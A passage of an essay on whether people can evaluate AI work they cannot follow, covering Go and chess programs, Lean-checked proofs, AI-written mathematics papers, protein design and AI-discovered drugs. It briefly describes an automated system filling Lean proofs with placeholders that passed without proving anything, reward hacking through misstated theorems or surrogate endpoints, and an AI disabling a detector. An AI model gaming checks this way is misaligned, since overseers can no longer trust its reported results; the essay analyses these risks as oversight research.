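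Better evidence on the cause comes from South Korea. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those serving in the army without access did not. The review also describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The timing suggests that watching AlphaGo's games in 2016 taught professionals less than questioning a program themselves did, as in Filan's account of openings.

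Humans remain far behind Go programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) reports that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo rating scale, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player this far behind would win about one game in 1,600. But the gap may look smaller in handicap games. In 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat the program KataGo in two games out of three with a two-stone handicap. Lantz, in *go lives*, compares this handicap to one extra move at the start.

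### Teaching chess grandmasters

The Go players worked out for themselves what to learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract specific ideas from AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, and teach them. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

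The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines it chose from the lines its search rejected. If *z*<sup>+</sup><sub>*t*</sub> and *z*<sup>−</sup><sub>*t*</sub> are the network's activations at step *t* of a chosen and a rejected line, they sought the sparsest vector *v* for which

*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup><sub>*t*</sub> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup><sub>*t*</sub> at every step.

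They treated each such vector as a candidate concept and collected chess positions where it applied. They kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, without any label or explanation of the concepts, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

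| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White could sacrifice the queen and come out better off, but White would have been lost if Black's pawn had not advanced. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever".

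The study is small and has no control group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. It also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts at the teachability stage alone. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the final round grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. An overseer who did the same would reject the best action despite having noticed it.

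### The final score

Experts can evaluate more of what Go programs do when they have time to think, can play a line forward, or have studied with the program. All three are unusually easy in a board game. Players can try ten moves and take them back without consequences, and the rules guarantee that the same moves would lead to the same position in a real game. A company that reorganises itself on an AI's advice cannot undo the change without consequences, or be sure beforehand that the result will match what it imagined.

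Go also has a final score that nobody disputes. Farquhar and colleagues argue that move 37 was good because AlphaGo trained on a reward for winning, which was exactly what its designers wanted. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the error, and people can't always tell which.

The teaching results also depend on the score. Schut and colleagues could mark the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's because AlphaZero is undoubtedly strong at chess. If researchers ran the same study with an AI that advises governments on strategy, a rise from 25% to 47% would show that officials agreed with the AI more often, but not that the officials or the AI were right.

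## Mathematics: proofs that a machine checks

Mathematics comes closer than most fields to having an undisputed result, like the final score in a game of Go. A computer can now check whether a proof follows from the axioms, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read. An overseer can therefore find out whether an AI's proof is valid, even if the overseer could never have produced it or followed it.

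### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Checking one by hand would take far too long, so mathematicians write the proof in a programming language and check it with a program called a proof assistant. The most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Anyone can cite these in a new proof instead of proving them again.

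Lean has two main parts. The larger one, the elaborator, turns what a person or an AI has written into a long chain of elementary steps. The smaller one, the kernel, checks each step. Roughly, the kernel accepts a line B only if earlier lines establish both A and "if A then B"; otherwise it rejects the proof. A fault in the elaborator does no harm, because the kernel still rejects any wrong step. Nobody has to trust the proof's author either, so an overseer doesn't need to know what an AI was thinking while it wrote the proof.

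The kernel can have bugs too, and Lean's has had at least one that could let a false proof through. Programmers have therefore written separate versions of the kernel in other languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

### A proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement says what the mathematician meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime (11 and 13, for example). They write this in Lean:

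`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, (p > n ∧ p.Prime) → (p + 2).Prime`

In words, for every number *n* there is a number *p* such that, if *p* is a prime larger than *n*, then *p* + 2 is prime. The proof takes one line: choose *p* = 0. Zero is never a prime larger than *n*, so the "if" part is false, and logic counts an "if … then" sentence with a false first part as true. The kernel accepts the proof. The mathematician should have written "and" (∧) instead of the arrow:

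`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, (p > n ∧ p.Prime) ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

Choosing zero no longer works, and the statement is now the conjecture that mathematicians have struggled with for well over a century.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a related example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He writes out what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and somebody will wonder why every attempt fails. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse, because Lean accepts the proof and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement. An AI rewarded for each accepted proof has an incentive to find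 such mistakes, so reward hacking is possible even when a machine checks the proofs.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. One team had an automated system try to formalise the disproof in Lean. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that Lean's libraries lacked the number theory the system needed, and that the system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team finished only by assuming the two deepest results. In late June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided ChatGPT to a complete formalisation with no extra assumptions, according to a post quoted on the link blog skybrian-links.

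### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians were using computers in proofs decades before AI could write proofs. The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them all. Nobody could realistically repeat the work by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier settled most of the remaining doubts by formalising the entire proof, including the computation, in an older proof assistant called Coq.

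The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computation. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and declared themselves "99%" certain, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales decided that only a machine could settle the matter, and began a formalisation that lasted from 2003 to 2014. By his estimate, it took about 20 person-years of work and came to about 500,000 lines.

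Few theorems were worth that much effort to formalise. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Buzzard had been leading a human effort to do the same on a five-year grant. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since people already had a proof. But if an AI can formalise its own proofs this quickly, checking them takes much less effort, and an overseer can routinely demand a formal version.

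### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour proof changed what mathematics is. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's proof. To accept it, people had to trust that a computer had run correctly, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians had accepted something like an experiment in a subject that was supposed to rest on reason alone.

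Paul Teller replied that surveyability is about how people check proofs, not what a proof is, so a proof too long to read is still a proof, and a computer is a new way to check it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker doubted that much had changed, since mathematicians had always relied on long calculations and assumed that whoever did them had made no mistakes. Mathematicians also rely on each other, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" because no researcher can personally verify every result.

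Proof assistants help the critics' case, since several independent kernels are surely more reliable than a tired referee. But they don't give the reader the experience that Tymoczko thought was missing. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. That standard is reasonable for personal knowledge but seems too strict for deciding whether to act on a theorem.

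In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the unease about the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to know why it was true, and they couldn't learn that from the computer's check of the cases. On this view, an unreadable proof may be entirely correct and still leave mathematicians with most of their work, which is to understand why the theorem is true.

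How much is lost depends on what people want the theorem for. An engineer can use a formula without knowing why it holds. Mathematicians usually want ideas they can apply elsewhere, and Park recounts that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument against Erdős's conjecture before other mathematicians could absorb it. But mathematicians can also use a result without understanding its proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on an AI proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. He said the result spared him some technical difficulties in his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

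A formal check can also help people understand a proof. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it. Scholze described the program as an assistant for finding a way through a jungle.

### The 722 manuscripts

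On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

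Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the code doesn't always prove what the manuscript claims. On Xena, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and some of the code it published with the papers was apparently unfinished. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet run all the necessary tests on many of the files, though he had no reason to expect failures.

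Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others within about a day. A wrong sign in one manuscript had invalidated its central argument and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had a formal proof. OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's later *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), following *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding it.

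The other unformalised manuscripts are hard to assess. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of these roughly 400 manuscripts are wrong. There would then be about 20 false results, and a mathematician who built on three manuscripts chosen at random would have a 14% chance of relying on at least one false result.

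Reading the manuscripts is slow and often unrewarding. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Buzzard went through thirty in his own area, number theory, and found only seven that interested him and one that Lean had verified. The proof of the Hodge result that Kim found useful had still not been verified in late November.

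A false informal proof can also be convincing. In *Gödel Test* (2025), Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave GPT-5 five fairly simple optimisation problems that had no published solutions. It produced nearly correct proofs for the three easiest and failed on the other two, with arguments that could look plausible until an expert checked them in detail. Models have improved a lot since then, which makes errors rarer but probably harder to spot. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, OpenAI concedes that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". The kernel checks a proof the same way however persuasive its style or famous its author.

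### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge said that a printed proof would be far too long for any human to check, so he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

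A day later the developers and users of Lean certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did it:

1. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
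4. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. This deals with a danger Christiano raised, that an AI judged by results could disable the detector instead of stopping the attack.

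People can therefore evaluate the proof but not yet understand it. Alpöge said that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered" much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An overseer willing to approve whatever they could reliably check had an answer in a day, but would have had to reject the proof if they approved only arguments they could follow. The overseer faces a worse choice with the inscrutable physics behind Christiano's particle accelerator, because no kernel can check it.

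The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft that explains the methods.

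Two other claims show what can go wrong even when a proof could in principle be checked. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who reads the paper to learn why the result holds may be studying an argument that no machine has checked. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Outsiders can't evaluate it for now because OpenAI is withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists reviews them.

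### What people still have to judge

Somebody must check that the formal statement and its definitions are right. The Riemann Hypothesis was an easy case, because its statement was short and Mathlib already contained the definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

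Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against accidental errors, since a mistake in one definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against an AI choosing definitions to make its job easier. Mathlib avoids this problem by having human experts check every definition, which is slow. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

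People also choose which questions to ask, though AI may be taking over some of this. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspect that the model itself posed some of the problems in the 722 manuscripts, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's question about this.

Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem matters. Thousands of true statements about prime numbers interest no one, and the kernel would accept their proofs too. Lean doesn't check whether the ideas are new either. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, experts complained that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, Scientific American reported. Judging importance and originality takes the kind of expert opinion that divided the NeurIPS committees, and experts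 have more to read when many more correct theorems are produced.

### Fields without a formal statement of the goal

In mathematics, what people want to know can itself be a formal statement. Once they have written it correctly, the kernel checks the proof the same way whether a student or an AI far cleverer than any human wrote it. In terms of the evaluable set *E*, the judged validity of a formal proof equals its true validity, apart from bugs in the checkers, so the overseer doesn't have to become smarter as the AI does.

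No comparable statement exists for "this drug is safe for children" or "this reorganisation will help the company". Someone could build a mathematical model of the body and prove that the drug does no harm in it, but even a perfect proof would not cover an organ that the model left out. Park, who wants AI systems to put the critical claims behind important decisions in machine-checkable form, concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Proposals to require proofs that an AI's actions are safe face the same difficulty. A mathematician can find the fault in the twin prime example by reading one line of code, but finding the missing organ takes experiments that compare the model with real bodies.

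## Medicines and proteins: results that are tested before they are understood

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade gave lithium salts to ten patients with mania, and they became much calmer. The theory that had led him to lithium, about toxins in urine, turned out to be wrong. Other psychiatrists confirmed the effect in controlled trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970. Researchers still disagree about how it works.

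Researchers can test whether a drug works even if no one knows how it works. They assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, so the two groups differ only by chance in everything else. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes have little effect on the results. If the treated group does better by more than chance would explain, the drug probably works, whether a psychiatrist or an AI proposed it. The trial brings the drug's judged value *J* close to its true value *V*, at least for the effects it measures.

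### Predicted protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape can take months or years. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, and nobody can follow how it reaches a given prediction.

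Researchers test such programs in a contest called CASP. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, so the programs cannot have memorised the answers. Entrants predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable with a laboratory measurement.

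AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A predicted position that scores above 90 is usually very accurate, while a score below 50 means that part of the protein may have no fixed shape. A chemist who wants a drug to fit a particular pocket can start work if the amino acids around it score 95, but should ask for a measurement if they score 45. The engineers choosing a battery design had no such scores to show which designs they could judge correctly. But when Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data in 2023, they found that some very confident ones were wrong, both in details and in how large parts of the protein fitted together. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

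AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules. AI systems now design new proteins as well. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two versions of Claude designed small proteins to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Claude generated candidates with specialised programs and screened them by computer, then two outside laboratories made and tested its final choices. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the results are self-reported and have not had outside peer review.

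Nearly three quarters of the designs that passed Claude's screening failed in the laboratory. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to work. For TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, one model found several binders while the other, generally more capable model found none, and Anthropic doesn't know why. The laboratories couldn't judge the designs for another target because the protein clumped together during the tests. Such failures and uncertain results are tolerable when a failed design costs little money and hurts nobody.

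### Rentosertib

Binding to a target is only an early step towards a medicine. Insilico Medicine says that generative AI discovered and designed its drug rentosertib, and that this is the first such drug to reach phase 3, the large trials that normally come before approval. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it.

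Insilico used one AI system to choose a protein to block, TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a drug candidate took roughly 18 months. It also reports a safety trial in 78 healthy people.

The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, enrolled 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, equal groups took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks, and all patients could continue their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium, but were rare.

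The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group. This is promising but weak evidence, because each group had only about 18 patients. If two patients in the 60 mg group had each gained an extra 500 mL for unrelated reasons, that would have raised the group's average by 56 mL, nearly half the difference between the groups.

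In the next test, 320 patients will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial involves 47 Chinese centres and will mainly measure how fast lung capacity declines over a year. The first patient received a dose in September 2026.

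Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, says in a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. A company that only tested targets its own scientists would have chosen might never have tried it. Once the AI had suggested TNIK, biologists could block it in animals and see that there was less scarring, so people now understand part of how rentosertib works.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

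An AI can also make a discovery that is much harder to test than to announce. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude had found an unknown system in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and that about 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20.

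One AI agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the new system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

So far, the tests show only that the repeats produce RNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the scientists found small RNA molecules from the repeats in data from a 2022 experiment, and again after putting the repeats into *E. coli*. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these molecules to make DNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic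 unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he told the UN Security Council the finding was "preliminary". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had already found the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had worked on it for four years and shared its findings with Claude. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says the group identified the sequences in 2022 but had not published them. Claude had access to his thesis drafts and the laboratory's shared folders. He also says the system is nothing like CRISPR.

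Mestre concedes that he can't prove Claude learned from his files. He finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and steered the search more, than the company suggests. Anthropic denies that Claude drew on his work. Yoon and colleagues have transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA and recognises the repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did during the search, but they can't show what the model had learned in training.

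Laboratory work can eventually establish what ART does, but not who found it first or how much the AI did alone. Those two facts matter to anyone using the case to predict how much AI will speed up biology. The search produced 20 candidates in less than a day, and finding out what even one of them does may take far longer.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

A trial can only reveal a harm that happens often enough to show up in it. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is

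(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>.

This comes to about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. So at 95% confidence, the trial rules out risks above 1 in 1,000 but not smaller ones. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if *n* people take a drug and nobody is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

| People who took the drug, none harmed | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible cases among a million users |
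|---|---|---|
| 53 (about as many as took rentosertib in phase 2a) | 1 in 18 | 55,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Common illnesses are even harder to attribute to a drug. If a drug raises the risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.2%, researchers who give it to 3,000 people and a placebo to another 3,000 should expect 36 heart attacks in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group. Chance alone often produces a difference that large, so they would probably miss the added risk. Among a million users, the drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks.

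Regulators accept this uncertainty partly because most drugs are for people who are already ill. They also accept it because they can keep collecting reports after approval, in effect running a larger and less careful trial on the first million users, and can withdraw the drug if necessary.

### Delayed harms and actions with no small version

Enrolling more patients in a trial doesn't help detect a harm that appears years after the trial ends. From the 1940s until 1971, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES, hoping to prevent miscarriages. That year, researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed 30,000 women until they gave birth would have missed this cancer.

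Researchers can shorten a trial by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that changes early and is supposed to predict the outcomes patients care about. But the prediction can be wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people who had them were more likely to die. A large trial of two of these drugs later showed that they increased deaths, even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

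An AI that searches for molecules with the best effect on a surrogate could find more drugs like these, a form of reward hacking. According to Insilico Medicine, a 2026 study reported that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six tests. Nobody yet knows whether people who score younger on these tests after taking a drug will live longer.

Understanding is most useful when tests are slow. If biologists know that a drug acts on a hormone that shapes the developing body, they have reason to worry about its effects on children, even if the first case of harm won't appear for decades. Evaluation based only on outcomes can't reveal the harm until cases appear.

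Some actions can't be adequately tested on a small scale. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so a few modified mosquitoes could spread it through a wild population. Researchers can test one in cages, but a small release into the wild may not stay small. Similarly, a brief local test of releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet can't show how years of releases would affect the monsoon. People overseeing such plans have to rely on models and reasoning. Alignment researchers face a similar problem with AI systems that people might be unable to switch off.

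### Decades of biology in a few years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He uses "powerful AI" to mean systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners that design and direct experiments as well as analyse data.

Amodei starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often later than they could have. Scientists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s, but nobody used it for general gene editing for another 25 years. Amodei infers that talent is scarce, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and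 cells take time to grow.

Whether ten times as many discoveries would mean ten times as much medicine within a decade depends on the delay between having an idea and having a proven treatment. Suppose AI multiplies the number of new treatments that people start developing by ten, and each takes *L* years to test and approve. For the first *L* years, only older projects finish, at the old pace. After that, treatments arrive ten times as fast. Ten years after the AI appears, people would have

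*L* + 10 × (10 − *L*)

years' worth of progress at the old pace. With a delay of one year this is 91 years' worth, and with six years it is 46. But five years in, with a six-year delay, patients would not have noticed any acceleration at all. The formula also assumes that the projects don't depend on each other and that hospitals can run ten times as many trials.

Much of Amodei's prediction depends on short trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks AI could bring the usual time for a drug down to about a year.

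In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 reply to similar remarks in an interview, Teslo objects that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. Her example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Researchers can pick good candidates using an excellent rat model, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 58% for drugs in general. But fractures are infrequent, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

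Both have a point, because a better drug shortens the proof that it works much more than the proof that it is safe. If 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year and a new drug prevents nearly every fracture, a one-year trial with 1,000 people in each group would show about 20 fractures on placebo and almost none on the drug, which is convincing. Osteoporosis trials are enormous partly because current drugs are much less effective. But by the rule of three, 1,000 treated people can only rule out harms more common than about 1 in 330, however well the drug works.

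Ageing is the hardest case for Amodei. He suggests that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but nobody could confirm this within ten years by watching people live longer. He acknowledges that the field would need measures of ageing that stay reliable when researchers try to improve people's scores on them.

### Where the remaining time goes

For the drug rentosertib, finding the target and designing the molecule took about 18 months. Xu expects three to four years from the start of phase 3 to approval, even under favourable conditions, although each patient takes the drug for only one year. Recruiting patients, analysing the data and regulatory review presumably take up most of the remaining time. An AI that found targets and designed molecules instantly would save about 18 months, but people could save more by running the final stage faster.

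Some of the administrative delay looks avoidable. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified, and industry leaders told Teslo that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States. She also describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures, and blames its length on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process. Anthropic attributes many of the delays in drug development to policy and operations.

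Biology is slow long before any trial begins. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, that inserting a piece of DNA into cells takes up to a week and that human cells divide about once a day. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. One laboratory took six months to discover that an experiment was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A cleverer AI might have suspected the gasket sooner, but someone would still have had to check it.

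Regulators can approve a drug without knowing why it works, as they did with lithium, so none of this waiting is for an explanation. Letting people act on work they can't evaluate would therefore save little time unless they also skipped the experiments, which would be risky because only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. An AI that could reliably predict the results could change that, but people would first have to check its predictions against real trials. If it got 200 in a row right, it could still be wrong about 1.5% of the time by the rule of three, and it might do worse on a drug unlike any in those 200 trials.

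## Software: when review sets the pace

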